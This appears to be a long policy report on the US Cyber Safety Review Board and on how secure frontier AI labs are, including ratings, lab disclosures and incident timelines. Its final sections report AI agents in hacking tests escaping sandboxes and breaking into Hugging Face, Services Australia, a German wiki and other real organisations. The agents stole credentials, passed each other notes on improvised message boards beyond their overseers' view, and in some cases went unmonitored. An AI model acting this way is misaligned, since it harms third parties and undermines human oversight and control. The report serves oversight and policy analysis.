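The board's members were unpaid, and all of them had other jobs. Tarah Wheeler, who runs the security company Red Queen Dynamics, has campaigned for an independent board with full-time investigators. She testified in January 2024 at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). She said that if the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) worked the same way, the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer would investigate air crashes. She also complained that the board's first two reports were too simple, and compared them to a crash report that advised pilots not to fly into the ground. The board's Microsoft report, released less than three months after the hearing, was far more detailed.

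Critics saw conflicts of interest among both the federal and the private-sector members of the board. Wyden worried that the federal officials, who formed a majority, might have to criticise their own agencies. Microsoft's Brad Smith objected to members who worked for its competitors. Microsoft sells security software as well as cloud services, so many of the companies with relevant experts are its rivals, its customers or both.

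The department handled conflicts of interest mainly by requiring members to step aside if a review examined their employer's products or a competitor's, or if they had a financial interest in the review. Three private members stepped aside from the Microsoft review, including the deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google. Two officials from the Office of the National Cyber Director and one from the FBI also stepped aside, and each agency sent one replacement. The department did not explain why the officials had done so.

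Recusal also deprives a board of expertise. Google had rebuilt its login system after a Chinese attack, so one of its senior security executives would have been unusually well qualified to judge Microsoft's. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the senators that members with no possible conflict would know too little about the systems to be useful. He proposed a core of full-time members, and substitutes with similar expertise for anyone who had to withdraw.

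Whatever conflicts of interest remained, the board's members told Microsoft, a major government supplier, that its security culture was inadequate. Their report is good evidence that the board could criticise a company, but much weaker evidence that it could criticise the government, since officials had more reason to protect their own agencies than to protect Microsoft. A review of the SolarWinds hack would have tested whether the board could criticise the government.

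### Cooperation instead of subpoenas

An executive order cannot grant subpoena power, the legal authority to demand documents and testimony, so in 2023 the department asked Congress for a limited version. Silvers expected the board to use it rarely. He said the NTSB "almost never uses it" because it gets cooperation anyway, according to The Record. But companies may cooperate with the NTSB partly because they know it could compel them.

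Microsoft answered the board's questions voluntarily. Wheeler argued that lawyers often clean up a company's account of an incident, and that the real answers tend to lie "about three layers deeper". A subpoena would probably not have forced Microsoft to reveal the legally privileged discussions it withheld, but could have produced budgets, internal warnings and testimony from the engineers who stopped replacing old signing keys. That evidence would have helped the board test its finding about Microsoft's culture.

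Miller gave the industry's objections. He thought it was too early to say what else the board would need, because CISA was still writing rules under a 2022 law that would require companies to report serious incidents. He also worried that subpoenas would damage CISA's cooperative relationship with companies, and that competitors on the board would appear to be using subpoenas against one another. Herr answered the first point by saying that incident reports were like the labelled tabs on a set of folders, and that a review board would supply the contents.

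Wheeler partly agreed with Miller. She wanted an independent agency to have subpoena power, but not the existing board, because its private members could seem to be attacking rivals and its officials could seem to be regulating indirectly. Her position suggests that Congress could not have fixed the board just by giving it subpoena power, since that would have made its conflicts of interest more serious.

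Relying on goodwill may also become harder after a critical report. Smith warned that other companies might cooperate less than he said Microsoft had. He had an interest in saying so, but the warning is plausible because Microsoft, which depends on government customers, still received a public rebuke and a congressional hearing, and other companies' lawyers would have noticed. Miller's members wanted a law that kept evidence given to the board out of lawsuits, enforcement cases and freedom of information requests, which would have made candour less risky.

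The draft bill from DHS (2023) would have made the board permanent, but it kept the board inside the department and let the Secretary designate the chair. The department also asked for dedicated funding and full-time staff. By July 2024 nobody in Congress had introduced the bill. Silvers opposed a separate agency, telling ProPublica that it would be expensive, take many years and draw scarce experts away from other parts of government. He may be right, but keeping the board inside the department also made it much easier to abolish.

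### The dismissal

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that the board's non-government members had been removed, but a corrected article, The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*, reported that no members remained. At least one member, former CISA director Chris Krebs, had resigned two days earlier.

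In the memo, Huffman cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and putting national security first. A department spokesperson added that it would no longer tolerate committees that undermined its mission, the president's agenda or Americans' constitutional rights. Neither named anything that the cyber board had wasted or done wrong. The order covered every advisory committee in the department, which suggests that officials had not singled out this one.

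Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, defended the decision. He said that the new leaders should be able to appoint their own members, restructure the board or decide whether a board was the best way to examine intrusions. Brian Harrell, a former assistant secretary of the department, said that most such committees are political and that the administration needed "ideological synergies". The law treated the board's members as advisers, and a new government is entitled to choose its own, but investigators need more distance from the government than advisers do.

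Critics focused on that difference. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), Steven Bellovin, a Columbia University computer scientist who had worked with two other department committees, called the decision dangerous and purely political. He predicted that new committees would tell the department what Trump wanted to hear. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on Green's committee, feared that the president would fill the board with loyalists and delay its ongoing investigation, but the administration left the board empty.

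### The unfinished Salt Typhoon review

The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government who had broken into at least nine telecoms companies. The hackers obtained call records of prominent people and the contents of some calls and text messages. Murray noted in *Trump has fired a major cyber security investigations body* that Trump's phones were reportedly among the targets.

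This case could have taught investigators more than the Microsoft one. The same attackers had broken into many similar companies, so the board could have compared them to see which defences slowed the attackers, which companies noticed the intrusion and how long that took. It might also have found companies that kept the attackers out. The case would also have tested the recusal rules, since Verizon was a victim and had an employee on the board.

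Some information about the attacks has come out in other ways. In August 2025, US agencies and foreign partners published technical advice on detecting and removing hackers of this kind. The advice helps network engineers, but it does not explain why particular companies left themselves exposed or what their managers knew. Rosenzweig, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, wrote in *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026) that the country never got an independent review.

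Rosenzweig wrote that, as of 20 November 2026, the United States had no such board and no national cyber director, and CISA had been without a permanent head since January 2025. He thought a board could have investigated a series of outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase and the NSA. Senators including Mark Warner had urged DHS to restore the board, according to Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*. Two bills from autumn 2026 would create new investigative bodies, as Johnson reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) and DiMolfetta in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

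The elections that month may improve their chances. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Thompson is likely to chair the House committee again, Starks wrote in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (2026). Maggie Hassan is in line to lead the Senate committee. At the 2024 hearing, she counted at least 14 government bodies that already carried out cyber reviews and asked what a permanent board would add.

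### Other designs

After the US board began work, Australia set up its own Cyber Incident Review Board under the Cyber Security Act 2024. The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, gave the job of reviewing cyber incidents to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| | US cyber board | NTSB | Australian board | EU mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Act of Congress | Act of Parliament | EU regulation |
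| Who investigates | 15 unpaid, part-time members | Full-time members and professional staff | Members appointed by a minister, with a panel of experts | ENISA's staff, with help from national response teams |
| Who starts a review | President or Homeland Security Secretary | The law requires one for every major air accident | The board, after a referral; the minister approves the terms of reference | European Commission or a network of national crisis agencies, if the countries concerned agree |
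| Access to evidence | Voluntary | Subpoenas | Voluntary at first, then orders to produce documents | Voluntary |
| Published reviews | Three | Decades of accident reports | No substantial record yet | No substantial record yet |

The NTSB did not begin with these protections. The US government first set up a body to investigate civil air accidents in the 1920s, Herr told the senators, and people fought over its size and independence for 50 years. The NTSB was once part of the Department of Transportation. According to DFRLab, it left after concerns about sharing a department with the FAA, to which it often makes recommendations. The cyber board had much the same problem with CISA.

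The NTSB also handles experts' conflicts of interest better. It lets aircraft makers and airlines contribute engineers to an investigation, but its own staff analyse the evidence and its members vote on the cause. Microsoft's competitors could have helped a cyber board in the same way without sitting on it.

Australia has copied more of this model than the EU has. Its board must not assign blame, and its chair can order a company to hand over documents if a request fails. But the minister controls the terms of reference, which resembles the arrangement that allowed the US department to pass over SolarWinds. In the EU, a government that missed an attack could refuse to approve a review of it. Both systems are too new to show whether ministers will use these powers to avoid embarrassment.

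A statute doesn't protect investigators completely. In May 2025 Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown. The agency kept its staff, its budget and its legal duty to investigate accidents, so its work went on. The cyber board had none of these when it lost its members.

### How far the aviation analogy goes

Aviation routinely learns from its failures. In her *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Wheeler, a student pilot, told the senators that she had once taken off alone with her plane's flaps in the wrong position, and she credited the NTSB's investigations with the training that saved her. In cybersecurity, she said, people mostly pass on such lessons by word of mouth, and companies delete their own reports when it suits them. More than 70 experts joined her in a project on what cybersecurity could learn from aviation.

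An airline cannot hide a crash, and investigators can usually recover wreckage and flight recorders built to survive the impact. An intrusion may leave only logs, which a good hacker will try to avoid or erase and which the victim may not have kept, as in the theft of Microsoft's key. The NTSB can also calculate how often planes crash, because the authorities count flights, but nobody knows how many state intrusions succeed.

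Hackers can also read a published report on an intrusion, learn which detection methods worked and choose another route. Mechanical faults do not adapt in this way, so repairing a cracked engine part can protect every aircraft of that type for years. US law treats deliberate crashes differently from accidents. If the attorney general decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the NTSB has to hand the lead to the FBI. The NTSB therefore does not normally lead investigations of sabotage, which is the closest thing in aviation to a state cyberattack.

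Most of the NTSB's aviation advice goes to one regulator, which can make airlines follow it. Herr pointed out that a cyber board, by contrast, has to address many companies and agencies at once. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained at the hearing that even in transport, many good recommendations go unheeded. Adam Shostack, one of Wheeler's partners in the aviation project, saw an advantage in the NTSB's inability to enforce its advice. He argued in Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Senate Hearing* that it leaves the board free to recommend complex or expensive changes.

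These differences limit what a cyber board can find out and how long its advice will stay useful, but they do not weaken the case for making it independent. If a crash investigator is not independent enough, other experts can at least examine the wreckage and contradict the findings. After an intrusion, outsiders may have little evidence besides the board's account, so they have more reason to care who appointed its members and who can dismiss them.

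## Ratings and company reports on AI labs' defences

None of these boards has examined a frontier lab. The public learns about the labs' defences from outsiders, who mostly judge from a distance, and from the labs themselves, which know much more but choose what to publish. In 2026 both suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic could keep out ordinary criminals but not a capable state.

### The December 2026 assessments

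On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones. Two people who knew the results told the newspaper that the companies were at or slightly below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, according to Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*. Protection against state hackers starts at level 4. The reviewers also identified a potential for "catastrophic misuse", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

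Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She thought this was well below what they needed against a country like China. According to Mehta's (2026) summary in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, she advised the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow their work on new models. Rosen also wanted the government to give the labs classified threat assessments and specialist help.

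Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. She thought the labs' spending on security did not match the dangers they describe (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal added that Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report and that neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

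Other outlets repeated the story less accurately. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) referred to new assessments "at" the two companies, which could lead readers to think that reviewers had gone inside them. The summary above Mehta's article places both companies below a "required" level 3, but nobody requires a lab to reach any level on RAND's scale.

The accounts of the Financial Times report also leave out details needed to judge the rating, such as when the reviewers did their work and what evidence they used. "Just below" level 3 could mean that a lab lacks one minor control or that it has a serious gap in one of RAND's nine categories of attack. Any rating involves a good deal of judgement, since RAND did not write its benchmarks as a compliance regime.

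The assessments became public two days after the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. American authorities said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, ynet reported. But such discoveries give foreign governments another reason to break into the labs, because they could steal unpublished ways to weaken encryption as well as model weights.

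### Earlier outside judgements

The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that researchers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, and that some leading labs had "pitiful" protection against espionage. Employees know things that are not in any public document, but those who agree to talk to critics may be unusually worried, and readers cannot judge their claims without knowing their jobs or what they had seen.

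*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a later analysis by attacksurfaceai, put frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3, enough to disrupt criminal gangs and insiders but not states. This is more favourable than the earlier judgement of "pitiful", but the two come from different people using different methods, so they cannot show how much any lab has improved. Anthropic, at least, has added many controls since 2024.

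### What Anthropic concedes

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report, in which the company assesses its safeguards and the dangers of its models. The 186-page report covers February to July. Anthropic published the first in February and plans a new one every three to six months.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarises the report's appendix on the security of model weights. According to the post, Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It calls these protections ASL-3, a level on its own scale that is easily confused with RAND's SL3. Sophisticated insiders and state hackers with novel chains of zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not know about or has not fixed) are explicitly "out of scope". Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself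 included, could meet the higher standard of defending against these attackers. According to Faisal, it said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 came out in 2025, and Anthropic's current models are far more capable.

Anthropic objected to the assessors' methods for the December rating, but it had already accepted that a well-equipped state could get through its defences, so the two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it claimed to protect against, which may explain part of the rating, because RAND expects a lab at SL3 to withstand insiders. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the assessors reasoned this way.

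Many state intrusions do not need a chain of new flaws. The SingHealth hackers, for example, probably began with phishing and then exploited weak logins. Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether it counts a state group using such methods as in scope. A lab might reasonably claim to stop those attacks without claiming to stop the same group's best ones.

Anthropic's statement about other developers is also weaker evidence than its statement about itself, because it can inspect its own network but has not explained how it knows the state of its competitors' networks. The claim also suits Anthropic, since a gap that every lab shares is less embarrassing than one that only Anthropic has.

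Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons:

- It keeps adding computers at different providers, and some of these providers have less mature security than others.
- Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers.
- As labs check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The last of these means that a measure against distillation, however sensible, can make weight theft more likely.

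### Ten controls and six hidden caveats

The appendix lists ten security controls, which fall into four groups:

- **Access to the weights.** A second person must approve access, staff use hardware security keys on authorised devices, privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and systems reject privileged operations from unapproved locations.
- **Movement inside the network.** Computers run only approved programs, and Anthropic divides its network into segments.
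- **Routes out.** Anthropic limits how fast data can leave and where staff can store it in the cloud.
- **Detection.** Central monitoring looks for unusual activity.

This is much more specific than a promise to take security seriously, and several of the controls match measures in RAND's benchmarks. But ai.rud.is noted that Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, then removed the caveats from the public version without indicating which six had them. The caveats could matter a great deal. DigiNotar could truthfully have publicly listed "network segmentation" as a control, despite all the exceptions in its firewall.

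Anthropic has a good reason to keep such exceptions secret, since they would be as useful to a hacker as to an auditor. Outsiders can therefore read the list of defences but can't tell which ones have exceptions.

### The 2026 hardening drive

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and this effort could override other work, including research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using many more autonomous AI agents than its access controls could handle, and it was adding computers quickly.

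Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The company has not said how many of the 150 engineers worked on security rather than reliability or privacy.

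Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, which is perhaps the most useful change for protecting weights. A thief who reaches the weights must still find or create an approved route to send out several terabytes. Anthropic also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, required internal services to verify each other's identity, retired old configurations and recorded more activity on individual machines.

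Blocking by default still allows exceptions, and Anthropic has not published how many it grants or how many accounts still have standing access to the weights. Microsoft's progress reports did give percentages, though these were hard to interpret.

The drive also shows how quickly a company's view of its own security can change. In the part of its safety roadmap dated 22 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it hoped and expected its measures would remain enough for it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". About six weeks later, its security team had decided that the defences were falling behind. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because most attackers are not states. But a reader relying on the February text would not have foreseen how worried the company would soon become.

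Anthropic also acknowledged a large omission in the drive, which had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Over the summer, Anthropic's models got into real computer systems during such tests. The company maintains that its internal security did not contribute to those incidents.

### Dates and doubts in the roadmap

Anthropic updated its roadmap on 19 October 2026. The table shows the goals that bear most closely on theft or sabotage of its models.

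| Goal | Target date | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Leveling up across the board": a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Under way; now extended to the physical security of datacentres and to platform security |
| "Eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | 1 January 2027 | Under way |
| A prototype of research under extreme security | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | Broadly achieved, by Anthropic's account, but with little work on physical security |
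| A check that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | A prototype runs on live traffic |

The roadmap is most informative about isolated networks, which RAND's SL5 benchmark requires for stored weights. In May Anthropic said that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had built test environments to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. This is more hopeful than its position in May, but still far short of moving all the company's work onto isolated networks.

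Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its models could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development. A foreign government would badly want such a model. The company expects to have finished most of its goals by then, but its main security goal is not due until July.

Anthropic put ordinary hardening first when it had to choose. It delayed the two research projects in May so that the same people could work on "leveling up", which it thought would bring more safety sooner. RAND's framework supports this choice, because weak defences against one category of attack cancel out strong defences against another. Anthropic has also said it will try not to weaken goals just because it cannot meet them.

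Outsiders will find it hard to hold Anthropic to the main goal. Anthropic could complete "a strong majority" of the items and still leave the most difficult ones unfinished, and it has redacted parts of the public roadmap. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps to govern the company can read the full version. The company also warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". No honest security team could, but this means that Anthropic is committing to do certain work rather than to keep out any particular attacker.

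### What the other labs have promised

Other labs' commitments aim to stop different kinds of attackers. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. It recommended protection roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. In the same year xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, aimed to prevent theft by motivated non-state attackers. This standard is clear, but it excludes state hackers, who matter most here.

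Meta's 2025 framework says that if a model reached its "critical" risk threshold, the company would stop development, limit access to a few experts, and protect the model from hacking and exfiltration as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition is a major qualification, because the measures Rosen recommends slow a company down and are therefore expensive. Theft is not an issue for the many models whose weights Meta has released for anyone to download.

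OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework made security controls a condition for developing models with "high" capabilities and called for regular outside audits of those controls. In a more recent cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues for wide but controlled access to its models' cyber abilities, so that public agencies, infrastructure operators and software makers can defend themselves. These access controls concern who may use a model, and screening customers would do nothing against someone who had copied the weights.

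Labs revise these frameworks often, so the 2025 texts show what each company was willing to promise but not how it defends itself now. Even a current promise would meet only the first of the four steps used to grade the advice to Microsoft, which is that the company has publicly agreed to act.

### Why public scorecards reward disclosure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on their safety practices. For the 2025 editions, its staff gathered evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, and a panel of experts gave the grades. Anthropic received the best overall grade in the summer 2025 edition, a C+.

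Reviewers who work this way can only give credit for what they can read. If one lab keeps its weights on an isolated network and tells nobody, while another publishes a detailed account of a weaker system, the panel will probably prefer the second. The published account is evidence of planning, candour and particular controls, even though a spy would find that lab the easier target. A company that ignores the questionnaire loses marks for the same reason.

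This is defensible if the purpose is to encourage companies to be open, and secrecy is a poor sign because it also hides neglect. But an overall safety grade covers much besides theft, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and planning for emergencies, so it is not an estimate of whether a state could steal a model.

Newspaper coverage can discourage labs from being candid. Articles about the December assessments quoted Anthropic's admission about state attackers to support its low rating. OpenAI received the same rating, but the articles contained no comparable admission from it. A lab's lawyers might conclude that candour earns a better grade from a summer panel but leads to worse headlines when the December ratings come out.

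### What each kind of source can miss

Anthropic's objection to the assessments is serious. Assessors without internal access cannot count the accounts that can reach the weights or test whether the outbound block works, and they may miss good controls, particularly recent ones that the company has kept quiet about. Anthropic made many changes between April and the summer, and it is unclear how many the assessors took into account.

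Lack of access can just as easily make a rating too generous. An assessor who reads that a lab requires two people to approve access may give it credit without seeing how often one of them approves requests automatically. Information like the six hidden caveats would lower a score. Anthropic's objection is therefore a reason to trust the rating less, but not to think the true level is higher.

Outsiders can also attack a system they have no permission to inspect. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI that year. A successful break-in is harder to dispute than a score, but it proves a weakness only along the route the hackers took.

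A company reporting on itself has access that outside assessors lack, but it can report only the failures it has noticed. Anthropic's August report describes several that it noticed late, none of which involved the theft of model weights. For eleven months, contractors who rate its models' answers used models with the filters against biological weapons switched off. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught, so nothing drew attention to the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a separate case in which contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models.

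Anthropic's internal monitoring was also patchy. Automated monitors reviewed what its models did inside the company, but their coverage ranged from 100% for some common kinds of agent to 0.2% or less for other traffic. AI agents were running without this monitoring on one very sensitive cluster, and the company found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. A thief copying weights would avoid causing that sort of damage. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

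These admissions make the rest of the report more believable, since a company concerned only with its image would have left them out. The commentator thezvi had doubted the value of such reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he changed his mind after seeing how much Anthropic disclosed, with the caveat "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers have no way to check that presumption, and they can check even less at labs that publish less.

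When the outside rating and the company's account agree, they are not two independent confirmations. Assessors with no internal access may well have relied on Anthropic's own publications and restated its admission in RAND's terms. The admission is stronger evidence than the rating because it goes against the company's interest. The public case about OpenAI is weaker because it relies more heavily on two unnamed people and on Rosen.

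### Why neither can test culture

The Cyber Safety Review Board based its conclusion about Microsoft's culture on the company's decisions, such as halting key rotation and leaving a false statement uncorrected. Even with this evidence, the board had to infer what managers had been thinking.

A rating of controls covers hardly any of a lab's decisions. It might record that the lab requires a second person's approval, but not what happened the last time that rule could have delayed a model's release. The lab's managers know what happened, but their own verdict on the company's culture would be weak evidence because their priorities are in question.

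Anthropic's account of 2026 comes closest to the kind of evidence the board gathered. The company paused most new features, a costly step that the board had asked Microsoft to take until its security improved. Anthropic also admits that by spring it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could check them. It then froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training for too long.

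These faults affect how models behave, not whether someone can steal them, but they involve the same conflict between speed and caution. Anthropic may have stopped work because it saw a problem, or because it had let output run ahead of its checks until it had no choice. An investigator trying to decide which would need the warnings that staff sent before April, the replies they received, and interviews with anyone who had argued for stopping sooner.

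## Security incidents at AI labs and who investigated them

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights. The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts, found no confirmed case as of December 2025, and none of the incidents described here, most of them from 2026, is known to have involved such a theft. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling models through commercial access, not of copying files.

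This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, since the CIA did not notice the theft of its hacking tools for about a year. Other incidents at the labs provide better, though indirect, evidence because they showed whether a lab could keep people and programs within their authorized limits, notice when it had failed, and report the failure honestly.

### People who got in

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stolen details of its technology from employees' discussions. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Stolen internal discussions can still help with a later attack. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and had taken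 no customer information. OpenAI may have been right, but no outsider could check.

In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that people were misusing its models. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's programming interface, and were using models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, The Next Web reported. For about two of those weeks, that included access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors could send requests to the model but did not take its weights, and they did not reach customer data or the company's core networks. Anthropic described the case in its August risk report.

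Anthropic acted quickly after a tip, but it had missed weeks of unauthorised use. It could not count on a similar tip if a spy were copying model weights.

Three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a model from its rival Anthropic. CBS News reported on the break-in on 22 September 2026. It may not have brought them close to the model weights, but an intelligence service has far more resources than three researchers and could presumably find the same opening.

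### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, labs test how well it can hack so they can decide what safeguards to add. They switch off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability, and run the tests in a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as many separate agents, each working on its own task. Between 11 and 13 July, agents gained administrator-level control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. They took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

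Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had detected and stopped an intrusion by an autonomous AI system and had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own network. A day later the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

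OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents, as its technical report of 26 August shows. The chronology in OpenAI's report includes these:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents that were supposed to be isolated left each other notes. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
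- **5 July.** After an outage, responders found that an internal software service had been under an intruder's control. They took it offline and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July.** Agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

OpenAI wrote that, in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. Singapore's inquiry was able to explain a similar delay at SingHealth because it questioned the people involved. OpenAI recorded the advice of 27 June but did not explain it, so readers cannot tell whether the on-call staff misunderstood the danger, lacked a clear rule or were reluctant to interrupt research.

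OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary it published with the report, that better monitoring would have helped. It already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this same incident, so the test probably makes them look better than they are.

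### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, beginning on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the cases.

All three took place in tests built by Irregular, an outside firm. Anthropic had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were online. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it.

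Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three victims on 27 July, then went public on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Without Anthropic's search, they and the public might never have found out.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar incident. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions. In this case, the organisation that ran the test also disclosed the incident.

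### Australia and the German wiki

OpenAI was much slower to tell the Australian government about a breach. In June 2026 its agents got into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of this in August. According to Johnson, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. OpenAI confirmed the breach publicly on 23 September.

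Hugging Face and OpenAI were able to compare evidence within a day because each was already investigating. Services Australia could not start investigating until it knew there was something to look for. The agency needed the chance to check for itself, even though a statistics portal may hold nothing very sensitive.

OpenAI was also slow to acknowledge an incident earlier in the year, in which a large group of its agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks.

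The table compares the delays. It leaves out the Hacktron break-in and the British test.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time until the lab knew | Time from then until a public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messaging system | Unclear | Unclear | More than a year |
| Contractors using Mythos Preview | An outsider, who sent a tip | Several weeks | About four months until Anthropic's risk report |
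| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 days after the break-in began | 1 day |
| Anthropic's three cases | Anthropic | Up to about three months | 6 days |
| Services Australia | Unclear | About two months | Several weeks |
| German wiki | Unclear | Unclear | Weeks, by employees' accounts |

The Microsoft intrusion was also discovered by an outsider, the State Department. When an attack targets another organisation, that organisation may notice it, as Hugging Face did. But the theft of weights might leave traces only inside the lab, where detection has been less reliable.

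### How near the models came to weights

The Hugging Face incident involved OpenAI's own network as well as Hugging Face's. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator control of a research cluster that supported the test machines. They also got access tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's cloud passwords and keys. OpenAI's summary does not report any access to model weights, but it lists tighter control over weights among the company's responses, along with stricter isolation and less internet access. OpenAI also locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible, to keep anyone from running it.

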